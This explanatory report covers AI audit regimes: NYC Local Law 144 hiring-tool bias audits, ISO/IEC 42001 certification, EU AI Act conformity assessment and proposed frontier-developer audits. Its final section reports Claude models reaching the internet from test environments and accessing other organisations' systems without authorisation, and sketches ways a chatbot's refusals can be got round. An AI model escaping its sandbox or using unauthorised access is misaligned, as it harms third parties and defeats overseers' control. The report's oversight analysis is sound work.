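- An independent auditor must have audited the tool within the past year.
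- The employment section of the employer's website must show the date of the audit, the source of the data, and the number of applicants, rate and ratio for each group.
- Applicants who live in the city must receive at least ten business days' notice that the employer will use the tool, and of the qualifications or characteristics it will assess.

Employers can meet the notice requirement by posting a general notice on their website. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, but the rules don't require the employer to provide one. Unless another law, such as one on disability, entitles them to an alternative, applicants who distrust the software may have to apply elsewhere.

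The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. The maximum could be much higher, because the law also treats a failure to notify an applicant as a separate violation. If that means one violation per applicant, an employer that failed to notify 10,000 people could owe $5 million.

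### Who may audit, and with which data

Under the city's rules, an auditor is not independent if they helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. During the audit, they may not work for the employer or the vendor, or have a significant financial interest in either. The audit fee evidently doesn't count as such an interest, since otherwise no auditor paid by the employer or vendor could qualify. The rules also don't require auditors to prove their competence. According to DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the department does not approve auditors.

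The rules are more detailed about data.

| Data | When an employer may rely on it | What the rules leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Its own records of past applicants | When it has enough of them | Which period or region to use, though the audit should explain any limit |
| Records pooled from several employers | If it contributed its own records, or has never used the tool | How much it has to contribute, and whether the jobs have to be similar |
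| Test data | If there are too few past records for a "statistically significant" audit | What counts as significant, and how to create the test data |

An employer with three years of ample records may not use test data instead. DCWP also forbids auditors to guess applicants' sex or race, a practice the ICO found at several of the companies it audited. Applicants who did not state their sex or race go into an "unknown" category. The calculations exclude them, but the summary must include their number.

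### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants whom the tool or the employer moves forward. The impact ratio compares this rate with that of the most successful group:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the group selected most often

Suppose 1,000 men and 800 women apply to the retail chain, and the model passes 200 of the men and 120 of the women on to recruiters. The selection rates are 200/1,000, or 20%, for men and 120/800, or 15%, for women. Men have the higher rate, so their impact ratio is 1.00, and the women's is 15/20, or 0.75. An auditor would calculate the same ratios for race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Asian women.

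Under a long-standing rule of thumb, US employment regulators generally regard a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's as evidence that the selection method puts the group with the lower rate at a disadvantage. A ratio of 0.75 is below this threshold, and selecting eight more women would have raised it to 0.80. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, does not treat the rule as a legal definition. A ratio below 0.80 is a reason to look further, but the employer may be able to justify it, and discrimination is still possible when the ratio is higher.

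Local Law 144 does not mention the four-fifths rule and sets no passing mark. The chain could publish its ratio of 0.75 and go on using the model. Other laws still forbid discrimination, so the chain might have to defend the figure in court.

### How a ratio can mislead

The simplest problem is that one applicant can change the ratio substantially when groups are small. The sample tables that New York City published with its rules include a group of four men and a group of four women. Three of the men and two of the women scored above the median, which gave the women a ratio of 0.67. If one more woman had scored above the median, the ratio would have been 1.00.

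Even groups of 20 are too small. If a tool treats men and women identically and selects each applicant with a probability of 30%, an employer with 20 men and 20 women will see a ratio below 0.80 about 62% of the time. With 1,000 of each, this happens in about one audit in a thousand. In the chain's case, the 95% interval for the women's ratio of 0.75 runs from about 0.61 to 0.92. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, but the auditor can't be sure that the underlying ratio is below 0.80.

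A small group that happens to do well can distort the results for every other group, because each group's selection rate is divided by the highest group's rate. If an employer selects three of five applicants (60%) from one group and 30% of every other group, all the others get a ratio of 0.50.

The rules let auditors omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This is a poor remedy because the reliability of a rate depends on the number of people, not on their share. In the city's sample, each group of four people makes up 2.4% of the applicants, so the auditor has to include it. In a pool of 100,000 applicants, the auditor could leave out a group of 1,900, which is large enough for a fairly precise estimate. The summary still has to give the omitted group's numbers and selection rate, so readers can calculate the ratio themselves.

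Pooling records from several employers gives a larger sample but can hide what happens at each one. For example, the resume vendor might combine records from the retail chain and an engineering firm.

| Employer | Men selected | Women selected | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail chain | 100 of 200 (50%) | 280 of 800 (35%) | 0.70 |
| Engineering firm | 160 of 800 (20%) | 28 of 200 (14%) | 0.70 |
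| Both together | 260 of 1,000 (26%) | 308 of 1,000 (30.8%) | 1.00 |

Both employers select women at a lower rate than men, but in the pooled figures women have the higher rate, and the men's ratio is 0.84. This happens because most of the women applied to the chain, which selects a much larger share of its applicants. Either employer could publish the reassuring pooled result. Pooling can also make two fair employers look unfair, if most men apply to the one that selects a larger share. Separate figures for each employer and type of job would prevent both mistakes, but the rules don't require them.

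For tools that give scores, the auditor calculates a scoring rate instead of a selection rate. The scoring rate is the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample. It works well if the employer takes the top half, but the chain uses a cut-off of 70, which may be far above the median. If 520 of 1,000 men and 480 of 1,000 women score above the median, the published ratio is 0.92. If only 200 of the men and 120 of the women score above 70, the ratio at the cut-off is 0.60.

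Applicants in the "unknown" category can matter just as much. Suppose a tool selects 300 of 1,000 men and 270 of 1,000 women, for a ratio of 0.90, and also selects 100 of 500 applicants who did not state their sex. If those 500 were 250 men, 75 of them selected, and 250 women, 25 of them selected, the ratio for all applicants is 0.79. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) found that the tools in published audits could often breach the four-fifths rule once missing data of this kind was taken into account.

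### What the audit leaves out

The New York City audit does not examine whether a tool's scores relate to the job. A tool that picked resumes at random would be useless for hiring, but given enough applicants, its impact ratios would be close to 1.00. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, regards job relevance as the central question for any screening method. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) explains that the law on unintended discrimination helps ensure that such methods reflect what a job requires, and that the Trump administration is attacking that law. The audit was already an incomplete substitute for a federal investigation, which is now less likely.

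New York's audits also omit age and disability, so they would not show the resume vendor's high miss rate for older women. In 2023 the EEOC settled its first case on algorithmic hiring, which involved software that automatically rejected older applicants. An audit limited to sex, race and ethnicity would not have been designed to detect this.

The law also treats each tool separately, but an applicant may pass through an advertising system, a resume screener, a scored video interview and a meeting with a manager. Modest gaps at each stage can compound. If women advance at 0.9 times the men's rate at each of three stages, every stage satisfies the four-fifths rule, but the overall ratio is 0.73.

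### Searching for the audits

Wright and colleagues carried out the main early study of compliance in autumn 2023. They trained 155 Cornell University students to search as job applicants would, and gave them up to 30 minutes for each employer. The sample of 391 employers came mostly from companies that had hired Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about jobs in shops or warehouses.

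| Employers | Number | Published an audit report | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both documents. The students often gave up after clicking through 17 or more pages, and they mistook some diversity reports and financial audits for bias audits.

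The students found no audits from the other 373 employers, but this doesn't show that those employers broke the law. An employer might not use such software, might use it in a way the law doesn't cover, or might have posted its audit where the students didn't find it. It might also still be looking for an auditor, have never heard of the law, or have decided to keep a completed audit private. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance" because outsiders can confirm that an employer has complied but not that it has broken the law. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

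The published results look suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.80. The ratios came from only 13 different reports, so a few favourable audits could account for much of the low number. But several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it, and some thought that many or most tools on the market would breach the four-fifths rule. One employer had removed a report with ratios below 0.80 from its website before the study began. Its reasons are unknown, and it may have stopped using the tool.

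The law gives employers a reason to hide bad results. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.75 gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it, while one that publishes nothing risks a fine from a department that seldom investigates.

By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central collection. Some employers had replaced the previous year's report with the new one at the same web address, so readers could no longer tell whether the ratios had changed.

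### Auditors without the data

Between July 2023 and January 2024, Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts who worked with the law. Auditors had great difficulty getting data from employers and from the vendors that build the tools. The law makes this likely because it puts the whole duty on the employer, and DCWP says the vendor is not responsible for an audit. The vendor may hold the scores while the employer holds the applicants' answers about sex and race, and an auditor must join the two to calculate a ratio.

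An auditor who wants to explain a low ratio also needs things such as the training data and access to the model. Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the city's rules leave the auditor to work out how to get access, which evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

The interviewees also disagreed widely about who counts as a legitimate auditor. Groves and colleagues identified four roles that auditors played, each offering different services. Most interviewees described the four-fifths rule as a flawed target that they still had to address because clients cared about it. The researchers invited 42 people, and not every auditor with a published report agreed to take part, so the most confident or the most frustrated may be over-represented. The account of the data problem is still credible, because it follows from how the law divides responsibility.

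### The State Comptroller audits the enforcer

In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller concluded that DCWP's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 was "ineffective".

The Comptroller's auditors repeated DCWP's review of 32 companies with published bias audits. DCWP had found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 potential violations, which nobody has yet proved. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the bias auditors, the data and methods, and the way companies had posted the results. The 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by researchers and campaigners, so they had at least tried to comply. The review did not cover employers that had published no audit.

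DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that DCWP did not use its own "Enforcement Workbook" or consult the city's technology office when deciding whether companies had broken the law.

The auditors also tested the complaints system by calling 311, the city's general hotline, about hiring software. The hotline misrouted 75% of these calls, which never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer in question. DCWP had received very few complaints and told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. The low number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance, because most calls don't reach DCWP and rejected applicants seldom know that software scored them.

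Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller's office took the opposite view, and DCWP's reply supports the office, because the department said it relied on complaints because it lacked resources rather than because it lacked the power.

### What the city has changed

DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to clarify its complaint instructions, train staff, keep better records, consult the technology office, and check that employers renew their audits every year. It also agreed to interview companies and ask for demonstrations of their tools. It refused to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, and it did not commit to investigating all the potential violations the auditors had identified. These refusals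 matter because better complaint handling does little about violations that applicants can't see.

Few of these promises have produced visible results. DCWP's public page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, lists what people can report and links to an online form, but in August 2026 it still offered the rules and guidance from 2023. That month, the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) still described the recommendations as something DCWP might carry out.

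Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, has been commissioner of New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) since early 2026. A November briefing by the law firm WilmerHale, *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), reports that DCWP has more money, more staff and a new research division, and that algorithmic decisions are among its early priorities. The briefing advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. In a speech described in The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, Levine emphasised enforcing existing laws.

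The City Council has not amended Local Law 144. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect city employees and applicants for city jobs, and leaves private employers' duties unchanged. No fine under Local Law 144 appears to have been made public by early December 2026. DCWP is now better equipped to enforce the law but has not yet shown that it does.

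### The case for the law

Supporters can point first to the selection rates that the law has made public for commercial hiring tools, in enough detail for readers to recalculate the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues have combined the results of all 116 audits into a dataset that anyone can download. Their criticisms of the audits, including that demographic data are missing, depend on figures that employers had to disclose.

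The law also created work for auditors and gave them a reason to develop methods. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), by practising auditors, turns the law's requirements into a set of audit criteria and argues that an audit should examine how people use a tool as well as the mathematics. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), of the audit firm Eticas, describe software they built to run the required tests and offer their experience to other cities and states. Within a month of the law taking effect, five vendors had published audits, even though the law did not require them to.

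Starting without a passing mark is also defensible, because a fixed limit of 0.80 would fail many fair tools at small employers and encourage vendors to adjust their tools until they just passed. A better rule might require an employer to explain any ratio below 0.80 that is unlikely to be due to chance, and to show that the tool measures something the job requires.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body whose staff took part in the auditor interviews, rejects the argument about the market, concluding that the law had "resoundingly failed" to create a robust system of third-party auditing that made hiring fairer. It reached that conclusion in the law's first year, but nothing published since contradicts it. The argument about data is stronger, although the published audits probably over-represent favourable results and can't show whether discrimination has fallen. One employer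 told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for New York jobs, so its applicants are now assessed by human recruiters, whose selection rates nobody has to publish.

Other states have copied only parts of New York's approach. Illinois has required employers since January 2026 to tell workers when they use AI in employment decisions, and prohibits uses that have a discriminatory effect. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, is partly based on New York's but requires notices instead of audits. Courts there may still consider an employer's bias tests as evidence in discrimination lawsuits, which gives employers some reason to test and keep the results.

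## Certification under ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act

Under ISO/IEC 42001, an outside body certifies how an organisation manages its work on AI, but does not certify any model. New York's bias audits, by contrast, examine a hiring tool's results and ignore how the vendor builds it. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, regulates both the management and the system for systems it classes as high-risk, but it lets most of their providers assess themselves.

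ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an "AI management system", which ISO/IEC (2025) define as the connected elements an organisation uses to set and pursue its policies and objectives for AI. These elements are rules, roles and records rather than software. The standard follows the pattern of older ones for quality (ISO 9001) and information security (ISO/IEC 27001). Certification is voluntary and open both to organisations that develop AI and to those that only use it.

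### What one certificate covers

In November 2024 Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, announced a certificate from Schellman, a US audit firm, covering four of its services. Bedrock gives customers access to AI models, many of them from other companies. Q Business answers employees' questions from their company's documents, Textract reads text from scanned pages, and Transcribe turns speech into text.

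A customer could infer that AWS had policies, risk assessments and controls for those services that satisfied Schellman. The certificate did not show how many words Transcribe got wrong, or whether it made more mistakes with some accents. It gave no assurance about Rekognition, an AWS service that can compare faces, because it did not list that service. It also did not cover anything a customer built with Bedrock.

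India's accreditation board, NABCB, reviews certifying bodies using a checklist, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). The checklist requires a certificate to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services, and the holder may not put the certification mark on a product or its packaging. The checklist also states that a certification audit "is not a legal compliance audit".

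### From the scope to the certificate

If the resume-screening vendor applies for certification, it first proposes a scope, such as "development and operation of resume-screening models". The certifying body must make sure the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. The vendor could still leave out a separate product, such as a tool that scores video interviews, and a hurried buyer might not notice.

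The vendor then assesses its own risks. ISO/IEC 42001 also requires it to assess how its AI could affect people and society. This matters because a hiring model that overlooks older women can keep them from getting jobs, even though the vendor may lose nothing.

The vendor then prepares a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it considers necessary. An annex to the standard offers 38 controls under nine objectives, according to Nexurion's *ISO/IEC 42001 : 2023*. The vendor can exclude some if it gives reasons. Part of its statement might look like this, with the controls summarized.

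| Control | Vendor's decision | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Assess how the model affects people | Applies | Whether the assessment considers older applicants |
| Test the model against set criteria before release | Applies | Test reports for a sample of the year's 1,200 changes |
| Keep logs of events | Applies | The logs for an ordinary week |
| Manage risks from suppliers | Excluded: "we build our own models" | Purchase records, which show that the vendor bought its text-extraction program |

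The exclusion in the last row is a mistake because a faulty extraction program could drop pages from resumes. The auditors would report the exclusion as a nonconformity, a failure to meet a requirement.

The audit has two stages. In stage 1 the auditors mainly read documents, to understand the design of the management system and judge whether the vendor is ready. NSAI, Ireland's standards authority, also reviews the scope and the initial design of the controls, and discusses any gaps with the client. In stage 2 the auditors check whether the vendor follows its own policies and procedures and whether these work. They have to use interviews, observation and records, and may use other methods, but they can complete the audit without running a model.

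People who did not carry out the audit decide whether to grant the certificate. Before granting it, the certifying body must verify that the client has corrected any major nonconformity, and if it can't do so within six months of stage 2, it must repeat that stage. For a minor nonconformity, it only needs to accept the client's plan for correcting it. The vendor's release software lets engineers approve their own changes at weekends. If the auditors rated this weakness as minor, the vendor could receive its certificate before fixing it.

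A certificate lasts three years. The auditors return at least once a calendar year for a surveillance audit, which covers only part of the management system but always includes complaints, changes and earlier nonconformities. In the third year they audit the whole system again before renewing the certificate. They may also visit at short notice, for example after a complaint. If a client persistently fails to meet the requirements or refuses an audit, the certifying body suspends the certificate, usually for no more than six months. If the client still does not resolve the problem, the body withdraws the certificate or narrows its scope.

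Anyone can ask the certifying body whether a certificate is valid and what it covers, but the audit report is confidential. The retail chain should ask the vendor for the report and the statement of applicability, because it could not learn about the weekend approvals from the certificate alone.

### Who checks the certifying body

ISO writes standards but does not certify anyone. Schellman certified AWS under accreditation from the ANSI National Accreditation Board, a US accreditation body. Accreditation bodies evaluate one another under international agreements. A company without accreditation can sell ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, so a buyer should look for the accreditation body's name on the certificate.

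ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for AI to the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. ISO (2025) intends it for these bodies and for those that accredit them. The earliest ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, including the one AWS announced, were issued before ISO/IEC 42006 was published.

Unlike ISACA's certificates for individuals, ISO/IEC 42006 makes the certifying body responsible for its auditors' competence. NABCB lists the minimum for each auditor:

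- four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection
- one year of experience related to AI systems
- 24 hours of training that includes auditing AI management systems
- ten audit days, or three management system audits, within the past five years.

The audit team as a whole must know about machine learning methods, data quality and bias, and be able to trace signs of a serious incident back to the responsible part of the management system. These requirements are sensible, but the minimum of one year's AI experience is low for someone who may have to question a developer's test design. The team leader normally needs experience of three ISO/IEC 42001 audits, though three information security audits can take their place until the end of 2027.

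Under the impartiality rules, a certifying body may not advise its clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also may not perform their internal audits, even under another name, or outsource the certification audit. Its auditors can point out a weakness but may not recommend a specific solution.

It can still be hard to keep certification separate from consultancy. European Accreditation, the association of European accreditation bodies, considers several certifying bodies in *Question 33.1 Impartiality*, most of whose contract auditors also work as consultants. If a client has taken advice from a consultancy connected with the certifying body, the general standard recognises a gap of at least two years before certification as a remedy.

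The client also chooses and pays the certifying body. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade auditors on a four-step scale according to who controls them. The lowest grade is self-review, and the second is review by another team in the same organisation. The third is review by a separate organisation paid by the audited party, which describes most certifying bodies. The top grade requires another party to appoint and pay the auditor, who must also have enforceable rights of access.

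ISO/IEC 42006 requires the client to report, before the audit, any relevant information it cannot show the certifying body, such as source code or raw data. If the certifying body can't audit the management system adequately without that information, the audit cannot take place until the client arranges access. Auditors of New York hiring tools have no comparable rule.

The certification chain checks procedures better than it checks models. On NABCB's checklist, the certifying body identifies which of its documents meets each requirement, and it then examines the vendor's procedures. Accreditation bodies also watch some audits in person. But the vendor's own engineers may be the only people in the chain who have tested the model.

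### What EU law requires of a high-risk system

The EU AI Act applies to particular systems and classes some as high-risk. These include systems used for hiring, credit scoring, education and border control, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act also covers providers outside the EU if they put a system on the EU market. The resume screener and the bank's used-car loan model would both be high-risk if they were on sale or in use in the EU.

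The provider, usually the developer, must prepare technical documentation before the system goes on the market. It describes the system's purpose, design, training data, tests, limits and arrangements for human oversight. It is much fuller than a model card and is not normally public. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, lets small and medium-sized companies, and slightly larger ones, use a simplified form.

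A high-risk system must also log events automatically throughout its life, and these logs can form part of an audit trail. The provider and the organisation using the system must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law requires longer. Six months would have been too short for Ruth, the nurse whose loan the bank refused, because she disputed the decision thirteen months later.

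The Act's quality management requirements overlap with ISO/IEC 42001. The provider needs written procedures for design, testing, data, risk management and reporting serious incidents, and must assign responsibility for each. Smaller providers can have simpler arrangements but must protect people to the same degree.

The Act goes further than ISO/IEC 42001 by setting requirements for the system itself, including its data quality, accuracy, robustness and security. It gives no figures for these requirements. Accuracy has to be "appropriate" for the system's purpose, so someone still has to decide whether missing 22% of suitable older women is acceptable.

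### Self-assessment or an outside body

In a conformity assessment, a provider shows that its system meets these requirements. For some systems the Act requires a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has designated to do this work. The table draws on *EU AI Act conformity assessment* and the text of the law.

| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit and other essential services, critical infrastructure, justice; most uses in policing and migration | The provider |
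| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, if the provider has fully applied the official European standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometric systems, if those standards do not exist or the provider has not fully applied them | A notified body |
| AI in medical devices and other regulated products | Whoever the law on that product requires, often a notified body |

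Under the text in *Article 43 conformity assessment*, a public supervisor replaces the notified body when police, immigration or asylum authorities are to use a biometric system that needs an outside assessment. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43 Conformity Assessment* sets out the choice of assessment for other biometric systems. The European Commission's *Article 43* page carried a notice that it did not yet include the July amendments, so the date of the text matters when looking up the rules on products.

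The resume vendor would assess itself. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* sets out the steps. The vendor verifies that its quality management meets the Act, examines its technical documentation to see whether the model does too, and checks the design and development process. It then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark. No outsider has to read the documentation first, so this isn't assurance in the accountants' sense. Supervisors can inspect the documentation later and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

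Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a notified body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation, then keeps the quality management system under surveillance. If the provider's tests don't satisfy it, the notified body must run its own. It can see the training data where necessary and, as a last resort, the trained model. These powers make it much better placed than an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor to find a bad model.

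Self-assessment is cheaper and faster, and outside bodies might struggle to examine every hiring and credit model. But the division between self-assessment and outside assessment does not depend on how hard a fault is to notice. A traveller rejected by a face recognition gate knows immediately that something is wrong, while an applicant rejected by a resume screener may never find out. The case for outside assessment of hiring models seems strong, at least for those that screen applicants at hundreds of employers.

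A system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. Changes that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment do not count as substantial, so the vendor could describe its routine retraining in advance and avoid repeating its self-assessment after each of 1,200 changes. This is practical, but it relies heavily on how well the vendor predicts the effects of retraining.

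### New dates and late standards

Most of the Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. In July the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. According to the amending law, the main reasons for the delay were that the standards and the national supervisory authorities were not ready in time.

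The missing documents are harmonised standards, which European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. Once the EU publishes a reference to such a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. ISO/IEC 42001 does not have this status. The European organisations have been writing a separate quality management standard for the Act, prEN 18286, and released a draft for comment in October 2025. Under the July law, the Commission is to have supporting measures ready "in due time", but the law sets no deadline for finishing the standards.

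The delay creates more uncertainty for the resume vendor, which has to work out for itself what "appropriate" accuracy means. It is a bigger problem for a provider of biometric systems, because without harmonised standards, or common specifications that the Commission can adopt instead, the provider cannot self-assess and must find a notified body.

Notified bodies were behind schedule too, because countries had been slow to set up arrangements for conformity assessment. The July law introduced codes that specify what each body is competent to assess. Three cover biometrics (remote identification, categorisation and emotion recognition), and others cover technologies such as text processing, generative AI and agentic AI. A body that already assesses medical devices, for example, may also assess the AI in them for now, if its original approval covered certain requirements of the Act. It must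 apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the rules for products take effect.

The postponement also gives providers a reason to release systems early. If a provider puts a system on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will not apply to it until the provider significantly changes its design, and the provider can keep selling the same system to new customers. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

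### How a certified process can produce a bad model

Suppose the vendor's policy is to release a model only if it misses no more than 15% of suitable applicants. In the test on its model card, the vendor's model missed 10% of 2,000 men and 11% of 2,000 women, or 10.5% overall, so it passed. It would also have passed if it had missed every one of the 100 women aged 50 or over, because the overall figure would have risen only to about 12%. The vendor could therefore follow its policy exactly, keep perfect records and receive a certificate for how it manages the model, even if the model rejected every older woman in the test.

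A good auditor might notice that the vendor had identified age as a risk but not tested for it, and could legitimately report that as a finding. But if the vendor reported results by age and judged a miss rate of 22% acceptable, the auditor would find no figure in ISO/IEC 42001 to compare with that rate.

The usual reply is that testing the model directly helps only for a short time. If the vendor's 1,200 changes a year are spread evenly over models for 300 employers, each model changes four times a year, so a thorough test of one version is out of date after about three months. If 2% of the changes make a model unacceptably worse, there are 24 bad changes a year. A release check that catches 90% of them lets two or three through, while an outside test of a single model would probably cover none of them.

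This reply is correct that a sound process is needed, but a certificate is weak evidence that a process catches bad models. The auditors establish that a release check exists and that staff perform it. They do not have to measure how many bad models the check catches, and one based on overall averages might catch none of the 24.

Auditors could measure how well a vendor's release check catches faulty models. The vendor could give its release team 30 deliberately damaged models, mixed with ordinary ones, without saying which were which. If the team caught all 30, the auditors could be 95% confident that the check catches at least 90% of faults like those, since 0.9^30 is about 0.04. NABCB's checklist contains no such test. Until certifying bodies adopt something similar, a buyer should ask for both the certificate and recent results, broken down by group, for the version it will use.

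### What older certificates changed

ISO/IEC 42001 is too new for good evidence on whether certified organisations build better models, but there is evidence on older management standards such as ISO 9001. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) studied a matched sample of nearly 1,000 companies in California. Those that adopted ISO 9001 were more likely to survive than similar companies that did not, and their sales and employment grew faster. Injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not.

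The closest parallel is ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, which sets no limits on pollution, just as ISO/IEC 42001 sets none on error rates. In *Covenants with Weak Swords*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) found that certified facilities in the United States reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones, after adjusting for their past record. This is encouraging, but managers who seek certification may have been going to cut pollution anyway, and statistical adjustment can't fully account for that. Pollution is also easier to measure than unfair rejections, so a factory's managers can more easily tell whether their process is working.

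Certification failed badly in the case of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. A German notified body, TÜV Rheinland, had approved PIP's quality system and visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008. It announced every visit in advance, and never examined the business records or had the implants tested. In 2010 French inspectors discovered that PIP had been filling implants with unapproved industrial silicone. The case shows the risk of relying on announced visits and on documents the client chooses to present. It doesn't show that an honest company with a certified process will make bad products, because PIP deceived its auditors deliberately. EU law now requires unannounced audits of medical device manufacturers.

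Changing who pays the auditor can also help. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not isolate the effect of payment, and a pollution reading is simpler to repeat than an audit of a management system. But accreditation bodies could try something similar by assigning certifying bodies to some AI companies at random and having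 a second team repeat part of the audit.

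## Outside audits of frontier AI developers

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers a management system within a stated scope, and an EU conformity assessment covers a product. Neither fits frontier developers very well, because some of their largest risks arise outside any product. Outsiders have tested these companies' models for years but have rarely examined the companies themselves.

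In September 2026, six companies promised the White House that an outside auditor or evaluator would check their safety controls. They have since agreed to hire one by 31 December, although most rules for such audits do not exist yet.

### Why the whole company is in scope

A frontier model can do damage before its developer sells it. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI have disclosed testing incidents too. Auditors who examined only the public version of Claude would have had no reason to look at the test environment.

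In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in detail how to audit frontier AI developers. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that researches and promotes these audits. The proposal applies to developers whose models are no more than a year behind the best and are not available for download. Auditors would look for four kinds of risk: people misusing a model, a model behaving in unintended ways, theft of or tampering with models and data, and harm that develops through use, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

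The main argument for examining the whole company is that a correct finding about one part can lead to a wrong conclusion about the rest. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. Suppose auditors ask a developer's public chatbot for help with cyberattacks 500 times, and it refuses every time. The developer could still pose a serious risk in several ways:

- Its own engineers use a stronger model without the chatbot's filters, and the auditors never saw it.
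- A week after the tests, the developer lets the chatbot run programs on other computers.
- The chatbot refuses to plan an attack but helps with harmless-looking steps, which another program then combines.
- Customer accounts are secure but the servers that store the model are not, so a thief could copy the model and run it without filters.

Auditors would examine an AI company's models and software, its computing hardware, and how it makes decisions. Training a model takes a lot of computing power, so records of chip use can reveal a model that the company has not mentioned. Interviews and decision records help auditors judge how far to trust the documents they receive.

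Much of the evidence is secret, often for good reasons. A full account of how a model could help someone make a biological weapon might help them make one, and competitors could copy a company's training methods if the details were published. When Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field at the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had only the access any customer had. Evaluators with greater access usually worked under confidential contracts, and developers could influence the timing, scope and publication of their work.

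### The four AI Assurance Levels

Financial auditors distinguish two levels of assurance, limited and reasonable. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for frontier AI developers. At higher levels, auditors have more access and rely less on unverified claims.

| Level | Access | What the auditors still assume | Deception they could detect | Feasible (January 2026 estimate) |
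|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of one system, some internal documents and interviews | Most of what the company tells them is true | None that is deliberate | Now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the inside of key systems, safety cases, decision records, staff in several departments | The parts they sampled are typical, and the company is not actively deceiving them | Cherry-picked results, but not sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
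| AAL-3, high | Years; all models, training data, computing records and relevant internal messages | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Most concealment | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; also short-notice inspections and several independently selected audit teams | Nobody has found a completely new way to evade checks or break well-studied cryptography | Even fairly small hidden training runs | Possibly late 2027 |

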